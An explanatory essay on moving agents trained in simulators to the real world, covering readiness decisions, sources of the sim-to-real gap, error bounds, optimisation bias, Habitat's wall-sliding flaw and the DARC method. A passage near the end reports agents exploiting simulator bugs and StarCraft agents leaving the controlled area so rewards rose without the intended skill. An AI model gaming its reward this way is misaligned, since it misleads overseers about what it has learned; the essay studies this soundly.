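# Training an agent in a simulator and moving it to the real world: judging readiness and how transfer fails

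## Why agents are trained in simulators, and the decision to hand over

Engineers who build robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents often train them first in a simulator, a computer model of the setting where the agent will later work. A crash in the simulator wastes only a few seconds of computing. Because a real crash can wreck the machine or injure someone, a *supervisor* (a person or group) must decide whether the agent may act in the real environment and be able to stop it. The switch from simulator to reality is the *handover*, which can happen all at once or in stages. Much of the supervisor's evidence at the handover comes from the simulator, and simulated scores can be a misleading guide to how the agent will perform in reality.

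Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which suits tasks where the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) illustrates this with chess. Everyone knows what winning means, and a program can learn how to win by playing. The program acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour.

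In an invented example, a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry medicines and samples between wards. At any moment the robot and its surroundings are in some *state*: the robot's position and speed, its battery charge, and where the beds, doors and people are. The robot takes an *action*, such as setting a speed for each wheel, and the state changes. This change is called a *transition*, and the probabilities of all transitions make up the *dynamics*. Each transition brings a *reward*, a number the engineers define beforehand, perhaps +1 for a completed delivery and a small deduction for every second on the way. The robot's *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over a run. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the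 return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ..., so at γ = 0.99 the reward for a delivery a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

A high return can hide collisions if enough quick deliveries outweigh them. The hospital therefore separately requires that the robot collide on at most 1 trip in 100. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe the standard way to write such a requirement, a constrained decision problem, in which the policy maximizes reward while keeping some measure of cost under a bound. If each collision has a cost of 1, the total over a trip is the *cost return*, and the hospital's rule is P(cost return > 0) ≤ 0.01. This differs from a cap on the average number of collisions. A robot that hits ten bed frames on one trip in 500, and nothing on the others, averages 0.02 collisions per trip. That is twice what a cap of 0.01 would permit, but the robot satisfies the hospital's rule because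 it collides on only 0.2% of its trips.

### One task, two sets of dynamics

The robot faces similar but different decision problems in the simulator and the hospital. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) model the real problem as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They write it as M = (S, A, T, R, γ), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the transition function, R the reward function and γ the discount factor. Their simulator is M* = (S, A, T*, R*, γ), which has the same states, actions and discount factor, but its transition and reward functions may differ. For example, the same wheel command from the same spot in the corridor might stop the simulated robot within 20 centimetres and the real one, on a freshly mopped floor, within 40.

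Real robots also see only part of the state, through cameras and other sensors. *Learning Switching Criteria for Sim2Real Transfer of Robotic Fabric Manipulation Policies* (Sharma, Novoseller and colleagues, 2022) allows for this. Its simulated and real problems have the same reward function, but the dynamics and the images that a given state produces can differ.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish two meanings of *sim-to-real gap* in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. One is the difference between the simulated and real environments, in their dynamics and in what the sensors deliver. The other is the difference in a particular policy's performance, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected return of policy π. They argue that an exact copy of reality is neither feasible nor necessary, because a policy may be robust to the differences that remain. They define the aim of transfer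 as finding the policy with the smallest performance gap, but that cannot be the whole aim, because a delivery robot that never leaves its charging dock earns the same return in simulation and in reality. The hospital needs a high real return and a low real collision rate, and a small gap matters to it mainly because it makes the simulated figures believable.

### Why training starts in the simulator

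An untrained policy makes many mistakes as it learns by trial and error. If the delivery robot learned in a working ward, it would spend its first weeks driving into furniture and people. Aljalbout and colleagues add that current simulators run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time, and collect data at a fraction of the cost of physical trials. Simulators also make experiments repeatable, which physical trials never fully are. Policies trained this way have walked over difficult terrain on four legs and beaten human champions at drone racing, so the approach can work. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a simulator also lets evaluators repeat dangerous or rare events at will and inspect parts of the state that would stay hidden in reality.

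Good behaviour in a simulator may not carry over to the real world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that when coding agents write robot programs, developers rarely measure whether programs that pass in simulation also work on the physical robot. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* identifies the danger as forgetting which uncertainties the simulator removed, and requires that the final evidence come from the environment that will be exposed to the risk.

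### A program between the human, the agent and the world

Abel and colleagues wanted to describe how people guide learning agents in a way that would work for any learning algorithm. They use a *protocol program*, software that sits between the agent, the environment and a human adviser and controls what passes among them. The program takes the agent's place in interactions with the environment, receiving a state and a reward and returning an action. Between these steps, it can consult the human, change what the agent observes or block the agent's actions.

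Training in simulation is one of the simplest cases. Before each round, the program shows the human the history of states, rewards and actions. Until the human answers "agent is ready", the program gives the agent a state and a reward, the agent picks an action, and the program adds all three to the history. The program then draws the next reward and state from the simulator, M*, instead of sending the action to the real world, M. Once the human answers "agent is ready", the agent interacts with M.

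So the human alone decides when to make the switch. Abel and colleagues write only that people commonly transfer an agent once it performs well enough, and they give no threshold, number of trials or test. The human can observe the process only through the history of simulated states and rewards, because the framework treats both agent and environment as black boxes. Suppose the hospital's supervisor reads in the history that the robot collided on 2 of its last 1,000 simulated trips, a fifth of the permitted rate. That figure estimates the collision rate under T*, but nothing in the history shows how far T* departs from T. The supervisor has to judge that from what they already know about hospitals, floors and simulators.

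Two further features of this framework make the human's decision harder. The agent may go on learning after the switch, so a spotless record can describe a policy that no longer exists a week later. The formal protocol also has a single switch from full simulation to full access, with no stage in between, although the paper opens with a household robot that engineers move among simulation, practice environments and real houses. The paper's experiments do not help here either, because they tested a different protocol, one that blocks bad actions, in a Pong-like video game and a small taxi-routing puzzle. The simulation protocol is best read as a precise description of common practice that does not specify how to test readiness.

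In the paper's household example, a robot training in the real world may damage itself, destroy valuable goods or harm people. In *Modular (“agent-agnostic”) Human-in-the-loop RL*, a talk on the same work, Evans lists several risks specific to simulation. Simulators may not be good enough, especially on weird events. Catastrophes may also be too rare for the agent to learn about them from a natural mix of situations. If a bed rolls out of a lift into the robot's path once in 5,000 trips, then 10,000 simulated trips contain about two examples. The engineers could stage the scene more often than it would naturally occur, but Evans expects training on such a skewed mix to produce a "timid paranoiac", in this case perhaps a robot that slows down at every lift door and delivers the samples late. He suggests letting a different agent seek out catastrophes in the simulator, training a classifier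 on what it finds, and using the classifier to block dangerous actions in the real world. The simulator's flaws could still affect the classifier, which learns about catastrophes there.

### The price of handing over early and the price of waiting

Sharma and colleagues, who worked with a robot that smooths fabric, define the problem of when to stop training in a simulator. Training raises J_sim, the expected return in the simulator. The supervisor wants to stop when J_real, the expected return in the real world, is highest, but has to choose that point without seeing J_real. They warn that a policy with very little simulated training can behave unreliably and dangerously on physical hardware, and that one with too much can overfit to the simulator's appearance and dynamics. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) listed a version of this question, when gathering more information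 is no longer worthwhile, as still unanswered for transfer from simulation.

The hospital can easily work out the harm from deploying the robot too early once it knows the real collision rate. At 50 trips a day, a robot exactly at the limit has a collision every two days on average. A robot with a true rate of 3% has three in that time, and the hospital may well withdraw it before anyone can improve it. The burden of waiting is less visible, because it falls on the nurses and porters who carry those 50 deliveries themselves each day that training continues.

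In other fields, waiting may lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used to compare 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every future the researchers examined. Kalra did not conclude that cars should go on sale as soon as they are safer than the average driver, because a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry.

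These totals depend on assumed rates of adoption and improvement. More important for a supervisor, the first scenario assumes that the cars are 10% safer on the day they go on sale, and RAND concedes that there was no accepted way to establish this before wide use. The model gives a good reason not to demand perfection, but it can't be used to determine whether a given car is 10% safer.

Part of the benefit in RAND's model comes from experience, because cars improve faster on the road than while they are held back. Real experience can matter on a much smaller scale too. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) compares two ways for a coding agent to develop control programs for a robot. The results were better when the agent worked with the real robot throughout, and ran simulated experiments to answer particular questions, than when it went through ten rounds of simulation before transfer. A team can only work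 this way where early physical mistakes are tolerable, which they probably are not in a hospital corridor and certainly are not on a motorway.

### How more training can make the policy worse

It would be natural to treat another month in the simulator as the cautious choice. It costs time, but surely the robot can only improve. The trouble is that simulated return has two parts:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π),

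where e(π) is the amount by which the simulator overrates the policy π. Training pushes up the left-hand side and is indifferent to which term on the right supplies the gain. At first nearly all of it is real, as the robot learns to steer and to stop at doors. When those gains run out, what remains may lie mostly in e: corners taken at a speed that works only because simulated wheels never slip, say. From that point J_real can fall while J_sim keeps climbing. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the effect simulation optimisation bias and warn that even a slightly faulty simulator can lead to behaviour that damages the robot.

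An older experiment on a physical machine shows how large e can get. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, optimised the gait of a four-legged robot in simulation and measured how far it walked in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best simulated gait covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm in reality. The standard deviation in reality was 425 mm, so some of these gaits hardly moved the robot. Only two numbers controlled the gait, so the researchers could map the whole range with 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak. Many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, so good transferable solutions existed, but selecting by simulated distance alone missed them.

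That experiment compares end results, whereas Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, followed the decline as it happened. A video game stood in for the real world, and the simulator was a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. Kieto trained a policy in the simulator and tested it in 60 real games after every update. In two runs, the policy repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins and then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. No measurement taken inside the simulator tracked the collapse (the correlations with real wins never exceeded 0.37 in size), so a supervisor reading only simulated scores would have had no warning. Kills and deaths in the real game did track it (0.84 and 0.82), because the policy was learning to stop fighting, which the simulator's errors had made look advantageous. This is one author's work on one game, and a learned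 simulator may well go wrong in ways that a physics engine does not.

Reports from physical robots suggest the same, though less dramatically. In *Sim-and-Real Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2023) trained an arm to pick up cubes by suction. They found that the policy with the best simulated results was not the best starting point for further training that mixed simulated and real robots, and they began the mixed stage when simulated success reached just 50%. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding contest, similarly reports that the latest saved versions of the policy had specialised most in the simulator's quirks, and that a slightly earlier version was a better starting point on the real robot. Neither result is a reason to avoid simulated practice altogether. Liu and colleagues also found that adding more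 simulated robots to the mixed stage improved training, although a real robot was learning alongside them.

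## How unmodelled dynamics make a trained policy fail

The amount by which a simulator overrates a policy, e(π), comes from differences between the simulator and the real environment. Some are *unmodelled dynamics*, effects such as motor delay, wheel slip or wear that the simulator leaves out. Others are in the sensor readings, the software around the policy, the range of situations covered in training, or the rule for what counts as success. Any of these differences could make the hospital's robot clip a door frame, but they need different repairs, so the engineers have to work out which one caused the collision.

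### Six sources of the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the differences into dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design, and list typical symptoms. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, counts actuators as part of the dynamics. It also adds two sources that engineers miss more easily: situations that training did not cover, and a simulated definition of success that differs from the real one. The table combines the two lists, with invented examples from the hospital.

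| Source | Example | Typical symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The real floor is more slippery than the simulated one | The robot overshoots or slips | Replay the same commands in the simulator and on the robot, and compare the motion |
| Sensing | The depth camera gets no reading from a glass door | The robot carries out a sensible plan at the wrong place or time | Compare real and simulated readings for the same state, and measure the sensor delay |
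| Actuation | The wheels respond late | Movement is jerky, late or unstable, above all at speed | Compare the commanded wheel speed with the measured one |
| System design | A safety limiter, absent from the simulator, slows the robot near people | The robot freezes or slows down in ways the policy never met in training | Connect the robot's own control software to the simulator, and compare the logs |
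| Coverage | Training never included a trolley parked across the corridor | Failures cluster on certain objects, layouts or starting positions | Break the results down by condition |
| Definition of success | The simulator counts a delivery at the ward door, but the nurse needs it at the desk | Runs count as successes in simulation and fail in reality | Check the simulator's success rule against physical outcomes |

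Most of these tests come from *Physical AI*. The system design test is based on Aljalbout and colleagues' advice to use the same software in the simulator and the real world, because a mismatched control rate, a missing filter or an unmodelled safety check can be enough to make a policy fail.

For the replay test, the engineers record a real run, feed its actions to the simulator, and average the squared distance between the simulated and recorded states. They can use old recordings and run the test before the new policy has moved the real robot, but the result covers only the places and speeds in those recordings. Running the same commands on the real robot several times also helps, because some physical processes, such as turbulent airflow, are so sensitive to their starting conditions that even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular run. If five real runs differ from one another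 as much as they differ from the simulation, the mismatch is poor evidence of a fault in the simulator.

A mismatch between the simulator and the real robot does not show where the fault arose. Suppose the real robot travels 40 centimetres after a stop command and the simulated one travels 20. If wheel sensors show that the wheels stopped on time, the floor is the likely cause. If the wheels kept turning, the fault lies in the motors or their drive electronics. *Physical AI* calls for recording the executed action alongside the commanded one because a record of only success or failure cannot distinguish these two cases.

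Short tests miss some causes of failure. Motor torque falls with the battery's voltage, which depends on load, temperature and age, and Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators rarely include any of this. A robot that accelerates well at the start of a shift may be sluggish by the end. Manufacturers often build filters and current limits into motor firmware that engineers cannot inspect. Simulated people usually follow preset paths with a few basic reactions, so a policy can come to rely on porters who always step aside. The simulator also adds numerical errors because it advances time in small steps, and these errors build up over long tasks. Engineers can check for these errors without a robot by halving the time step and seeing whether the simulated run changes.

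### Wrong parameters and missing mechanisms

A simulator may give a mechanism the wrong value, such as friction that is too high, or omit a mechanism altogether, such as motor delay. It may also include a mechanism that reality lacks, such as one that lets a robot slide along a wall. A wrong value and a missing mechanism need different repairs, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose the delivery robot is x centimetres to one side of the middle of the corridor. At every step the policy orders a sideways correction of k times x. The simulated wheels carry out the whole correction at once, so

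x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t).

Training will settle on k = 1, because the robot then returns to the middle in a single step.

Now suppose the real wheels deliver only 80% of each correction, so the simulator has a parameter set to 1 that should be 0.8. A robot that starts 10 cm off is 2 cm off after one step and 0.4 cm off after two. The policy works almost as well as before, and engineers who measure the wheels can enter 0.8 in the simulator and retrain.

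Suppose instead that the real wheels deliver the full correction, but one step late. Then x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1), and with k = 1 the offset runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10. The robot weaves from side to side forever. With a two-step delay the weaving grows, and after nine steps the robot is 30 cm off. With the one-step delay, a gentler policy with k = 0.25 would bring the robot back smoothly (10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9). But in a simulator without delay it earns a lower return than k = 1, so training there will not produce it.

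No value for wheel strength can repair this simulator. Fitting one to the recorded offsets gives 0 for the first step, when the offset stayed at 10 cm, and 1 for the second, when it fell from 10 cm to 0. No value fits the third step, when the robot left the middle of the corridor although it had no offset to correct. A best-fitting value that keeps changing between measurements suggests that the simulator lacks a mechanism. *Physical AI* recommends testing at speeds, loads and points of contact outside the data used for fitting, because a correct parameter will still work there but a missing mechanism will cause errors. It lists the twisting of cables and the give in a gripper's soft pad as mechanisms whose omission no parameter value can repair.

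Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of fault as a hidden variable. A walking robot may observe the same state on snow and on dry ground, but the same action leads to different next states because the observed state omits friction. The intuitive remedy, they write, is to add the missing variable to the state. In the corridor, the missing variable is the correction still on its way to the wheels. Once the state includes it, the next offset again depends only on the current state and action, as a Markov decision process requires.

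It isn't always clear whether a simulator has a wrong parameter or is missing a mechanism. Friction looks like a simple parameter, but real friction changes with how fast two surfaces slide over each other. A value measured at walking pace may be wrong in an emergency stop because the simulator leaves out this dependence on speed.

The engineers' next step depends on the diagnosis. If a parameter is wrong, they take measurements and adjust the simulator, a process called system identification. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that this may not work when the simulator rests on a false assumption, such as treating a soft body as rigid. The engineers then have to add the missing mechanism to the simulator, or train a network on real recordings to correct the simulator's output. Training across many wheel strengths, a form of domain randomisation, would not add a missing delay to any of the simulated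 worlds. According to *Physical AI*, a learned correction may compensate for a calibration error elsewhere in the system, fit the recordings well, and then fail at a new speed or load.

### How errors compound

The policy responds to each new state, so an error at one step affects the actions that follow. In the corridor, this feedback made up for weak wheels, because the robot could observe the remaining 2 cm and correct again. When the wheels responded late, the same feedback caused the weaving. An early error can also take the robot into a state that training never covered, where its next action is likely to be poor and to take it further from the states it trained on.

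*Physical AI* gives a formula for this in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert. Suppose a run has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows in proportion to T²ε. With 100 steps and one error in 1,000 actions, T²ε is 10. One factor of T is there because an error can happen at any step, and the other because a single error can spoil all the remaining steps. If each error added a penalty of 1 and the policy then recovered, the excess would be about Tε, or 0.1.

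A training method called Dataset Aggregation can bring the cost closer to that lower figure. An expert labels the right action in states that the learning policy itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error on those states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run. A small u means that the robot can recover. For the delivery robot, u is small in an empty corridor, where it can stop and look again, and large at the top of a staircase.

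### A bound on the gap in cost

A similar formula applies to errors in the simulator. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use it to limit the difference between a policy's real and simulated cost returns:

|C_real(π) − C_sim(π)| ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) × (ε₀ + γ·ε_T/(1 − γ)).

C_real and C_sim are the expected cost returns of policy π in reality and in the simulator, c_max is the highest possible cost of one step, and γ is the discount factor for costs. The *initial-state gap*, ε₀, measures how much the simulated starting states differ from the real ones. The *dynamics gap*, ε_T, measures how much the simulated transitions differ from the real ones, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with more weight on earlier steps. A greasy kitchen floor therefore adds nothing to ε_T if the simulated robot never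 enters the kitchen.

Both gaps are *total variation distances*. Each is half the sum of the absolute differences between each outcome's real and simulated probabilities. If simulated wheels never slip, real ones slip on 1 step in 1,000, and everything else is the same, ε_T is 0.001.

Suppose c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε₀ = 0. The highest possible cost return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, for a robot that collides at every step forever. With ε_T = 0.001 the bound is 100 × 0.99 × 0.001 × 100 = 9.9, so a policy that never collides in simulation could have a real cost return as high as 9.9. With ε_T = 0.01 the bound is 99, which is almost useless to the supervisor because no policy can exceed 100. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice for the same reason that T does in the imitation formula. At γ = 0.99 it equals 100, which corresponds to a run of 100 steps, so the bound of 9.9 for ε_T = 0.001 is close to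 the 10 that T²ε gave.

For a machine that moves predictably, the bound is even weaker. Suppose a command always stops the simulated robot after exactly 20.0 cm and the real one after exactly 20.1 cm. The two outcomes never match, so the total variation distance for that command is 1. Total variation measures how often outcomes differ, not by how much, so this 1 mm error counts as much as a crash into a wall. If every command had such an error, ε_T would be 1 and the bound would be 9,900 on a scale of 100.

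### Why the real gap is often smaller

Tangri and Calliess derive their bound from an exact equation. When the real and simulated starting states match, it reduces to

C_real(π) − C_sim(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × the average of δ(s, a),

where δ(s, a) = Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T*(s′ | s, a)] · V(s′), summed over all possible next states s′. T and T* are the real and simulated transition probabilities, and V(s′) is the cost return that the policy can expect in the real world from s′ onwards. So δ is the extra future cost that results from the simulator's error at one step, and the average runs over the same simulated visits as before.

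Deriving the bound from the equation requires assuming the worst about V, which is that every error takes the robot from a state in which it will never collide again to one in which it collides at every later step. A slipping wheel is rarely that serious. Suppose a slip raises the robot's future cost return by 0.05 instead of 100. With one slip in 1,000 steps, the average of δ is 0.00005 and the gap is 99 × 0.00005, or about 0.005, compared with the bound of 9.9. The robot that stops a millimetre late does even better, because its future cost return is almost the same at 20.1 cm as at 20.0 cm.

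Errors can also cancel, because δ can be positive or negative. The simulated floor may have too much grip in one corridor and too little in another, making the simulator too optimistic about the first and too pessimistic about the second. A supervisor shouldn't rely on this, because simulation optimisation bias favours errors that make the policy look better than it is.

The equation is no more useful than the bound at handover, because it contains V, the real future cost under the new policy, which nobody knows until that policy has run in the real world.

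Experience with real machines supports the view that many errors do little harm. According to *Physical AI*, walking robots trained entirely in simulation, with varied dynamics and learned motor models, now routinely work without further training. Robots that handle objects usually need some real data, because contact, deformation and vision all differ from the simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues describe research in which a learned dynamics model gave better results when it was most accurate near high-return behaviour than when it was equally accurate everywhere. They also suggest limiting a robot's speed at first, since slow movement is less sensitive to delays and modelling errors.

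### An agent that failed when it looked through a camera

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built an apparatus for measuring a gap directly, for less than 400 dollars apart from the computers. The task is the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained an agent for 10 million steps in the usual simulator, which supplies an exact image of the screen and pauses the game until the agent picks an action. They then tested the agent on 100 games in each of three settings, without further training:

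- the simulator itself;
- the same program, which still paused for each action, but with a camera pointed at the screen in place of the exact image;
- a full physical system, in which the agent again watched through a camera but the game ran on a second computer at 60 frames a second and did not wait. The agent acted through an emulated keyboard that held each key for 116 milliseconds, or about seven frames.

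The agent played far better than an average person in the simulator, but about as badly as a random agent when it saw the game through a camera. On a human-normalised scale, (agent − random)/(human − random), where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player, it scored 11.6 in the simulator, 0.006 with the camera and 0.021 in the full system. These figures average the middle half of the games. The plain average with the camera was slightly higher, at 0.032.

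The camera alone was enough to cause the collapse, so the result is mainly evidence about sensing and only weak evidence about unmodelled dynamics. The camera image was a little darker, blurrier and more distorted than the original, but a person could still play from it. Since the score had already fallen to the level of random play, the experiment can't show how much the running clock and the slow keys would have lowered this agent's score. Results from two other agents hint at their effect. One agent learned from the start through the camera, with the game still pausing, and reached 0.65. The other learned in the full physical system and reached 0.49.

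Those scores show that an agent can learn the game through the camera. But when the researchers shifted the cropped camera image by five pixels, both agents' scores fell to about 0.02. These agents had learned from real images and still depended on the image's exact position, so the original agent's failure probably comes partly from how such agents learn, not only from the simulator.

The study covers one game and one learning algorithm, with one trained agent per setting, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The researchers used a standard training procedure, without the varied images that engineers often add to prepare a policy for a real camera. The drop from 11.6 to almost nothing shows how badly an unprepared policy can fail, but it is not an estimate of the typical gap.

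Training in real time was also slow. Ten million steps took 0.3 days in the simulator, 8.2 days with the camera and 19.1 days in the full system.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

OpenAI prepared its policy far more thoroughly in 2019, when it trained a five-fingered robot, the Shadow Dexterous Hand, to solve a Rubik's cube. OpenAI varied the simulator increasingly widely as the policy improved. A conventional program chose the sequence of rotations, so the policy only had to carry them out, and the cube contained its own sensors. *Physical AI* reports that in ten trials the real hand solved cubes that needed 15 face rotations six times, and the hardest cubes, which need 26, twice. It gives no simulated success rate, so readers cannot work out the gap between simulated and real performance from these figures, the way they can for Mouret and colleagues' walking robot.

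The trials show how demanding a long task is. The hand completed 15 rotations in six of ten trials. If each rotation succeeded or failed independently, that would mean a success rate of about 97% per rotation, and the hand would solve about 41% of the hardest cubes. It solved only 20%. Small errors in the cube's position that build up from one rotation to the next could explain the difference, but ten trials are too few to tell.

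## State changes that are possible only in the simulator

An *impossible transition* is a change of state that the simulator allows but the real world does not, so T*(s′ | s, a) is above zero while T(s′ | s, a) is zero. For example, a simulated delivery robot might pass through the corner of a bed, or pick up speed by brushing a wall at a certain angle.

Such a flaw can look harmless because an untrained robot encounters it perhaps once in 100,000 steps. But training reinforces whatever raises simulated return, so saving ten seconds by cutting through a bed counts as much as saving ten seconds with a better route. After benefiting from the flaw by chance a few times, the robot may come to use it on 1 step in 20. The dynamics gap ε_T is an average over the states and actions that the policy visits, so the flaw's contribution would rise from about 0.00001 to about 0.05 during training, even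 though the simulator stayed the same. Engineers who measure the gap with an early policy will therefore underestimate it for the trained policy.

An agent in a simulator is bound only by the rules in the program, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising results. It doesn't follow the many unwritten rules that people respect when they drive a simulated robot. In one account, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. At first the playground had no boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. After the researchers enclosed the playground, the seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the engine let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to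 press a ramp into a corner at an angle that pushed it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

Software around the simulator can have the same kind of flaw. In a battle task built on StarCraft II, agents learned to walk out of the area that the training program controlled. The game's built-in player then took over their units and won. The researchers had seen rewards rising and assumed that the agents were learning to fight.

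### Why the best simulated score is too high

Even a simulator whose errors favour no policy in particular will overrate the policy that comes out on top. Let μᵢ be the true value of policy i and Xᵢ its simulated score, and assume that each score is right on average, so E[Xᵢ] = μᵢ. The argument takes three steps:

1. The highest score is at least as high as the score of any one policy j, so max Xᵢ ≥ Xⱼ.
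2. This stays true when both sides are averaged over all the ways the errors could fall, so E[max Xᵢ] ≥ E[Xⱼ] = μⱼ.
3. Since j can be any policy, it can be the truly best one, so E[max Xᵢ] ≥ max μⱼ.

The expected best score is therefore at least as high as the best true value, and usually higher. Suppose 100 policies are all worth exactly 50, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the best simulated score will average about 62.5. With 10 policies it would average about 57.7, and with 1,000 about 66.2. The errors also make it harder to pick the best policy. If one of the 100 policies were really worth 55, it would get the top score only about 8% of the time.

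Muratore and colleagues derive a simulation optimisation bias for a policy trained on a limited number of randomly drawn simulator settings. They prove that the bias is never negative and that the expected best score falls as the number of settings grows. They also estimate how much the policy could still improve, and use that estimate to decide when to stop training.

The right response to the 62.5 depends on where the errors come from. If they come from luck in individual runs, 25 times as many runs per policy would cut the standard deviation to 1 and the best score to about 52.5, and fresh runs of the winner would average 50. But if the errors come from the simulator's physics, each policy keeps the same error in every run, and the winner would still average 62.5 after a million more. Engineers can detect that error only by testing the policy in a different simulator or on the real robot.

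Assuming normally distributed errors may also understate the problem. An impossible transition may add 30 points to the few policies that use it and nothing to the rest. The top-scoring policy will then almost certainly be one of those few. Training also searches through far more than 100 policies, but they aren't independent, so the figures above don't carry over directly.

### The robots that slid along walls

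The best-documented case comes from Habitat, a simulator in which agents learn to navigate scanned buildings. In 2019 it was used for a contest held entirely in simulation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) investigated whether agents that scored better in Habitat also performed better on a real robot.

The researchers trained nine navigation models for 500 million steps each. The models differed in their sensors (a colour camera, a depth camera, or depth estimated from a colour image) and in the simulator settings used for training. The researchers tested them on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements. They scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, imported it into the Habitat simulator, and ran the same trips there and in the laboratory. In each setting, every model made five trips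 per arrangement and repeated each trip until it had been run three times. Half of the 810 runs were real, and those took about 40 hours.

A trip succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. A stricter measure, SPL, also considered the length of the route. A successful trip scored 1 if it took the shortest route and less if it took a detour, and a failed trip scored 0. For each measure, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine simulated results and the nine real ones.

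With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Nearly all the models succeeded on almost every simulated trip, while their real success rates varied widely. For SPL the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the real robot, so the contest's winner might not have won with real robots.

Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the surface, whereas the real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact. Several other simulators allowed sliding too, because it makes movement smoother for a human player. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so when a robot slid around a corner, the measured path cut through the wall. This made some routes measure shorter than the shortest possible route.

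The researchers then tried Habitat with sliding on and off, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, without retraining the models or repeating the real runs. The best setting, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. Even with that setting, someone choosing between two of these models by simulated SPL would pick the one that did worse on the robot for five of the possible pairs, or about one in seven. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, since each model had only 45 real runs.

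The figure of 0.844 is probably somewhat too high, for the same reason as the 62.5. The researchers tried 22 settings, kept the one with the highest correlation, and reported that correlation for the same nine models and the same real runs. Luck is unlikely to explain most of a rise from 0.18, especially since sliding has an obvious physical explanation, but a fair test would need new models and another room. (Later studies have measured such correlations for other robots and tasks.)

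In Kadian and colleagues' tests, the three models trained with sliding had a real SPL of 0.58 to 0.64, in the middle of the range for all nine models (0.33 to 0.74). These results are less dramatic than the paper's claim that policies which rely on sliding fail disastrously in the real world. Sliding mostly made the simulated results misleading, because the same three models scored 0.70 to 0.80 under the contest settings. The harm might be greater in a cluttered building. When the researchers turned sliding off in simulated homes and offices, the three models' scores fell from 0.56–0.66 to 0.32–0.36, but nobody ran them in the real versions of those buildings.

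### Penalising transitions that look unreal

Sliding was easy to turn off once someone had noticed it. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers) that doesn't require anyone to identify the flaw. As Eysenbach (2020) puts it in *Maintaining the illusion of reality*, an agent in a simulator should avoid actions that would reveal that it is in one.

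DARC adds a correction to the simulated reward for each transition:

Δr = log T(s′ | s, a) − log T*(s′ | s, a).

If a transition is equally likely in the simulator and in reality, Δr is 0. If it is likely in the simulator but rare in reality, Δr is negative, and if it is possible only in the simulator, Δr is minus infinity. Training maximises the reward r plus Δr, along with a standard bonus for varied actions.

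Nobody knows T, so DARC estimates the difference with two classifiers, networks that guess whether a piece of data came from the simulator or from reality. One receives the state, the action and the next state, and the other receives only the state and the action. By Bayes' rule,

Δr = log [p(real | s, a, s′) / p(sim | s, a, s′)] − log [p(real | s, a) / p(sim | s, a)].

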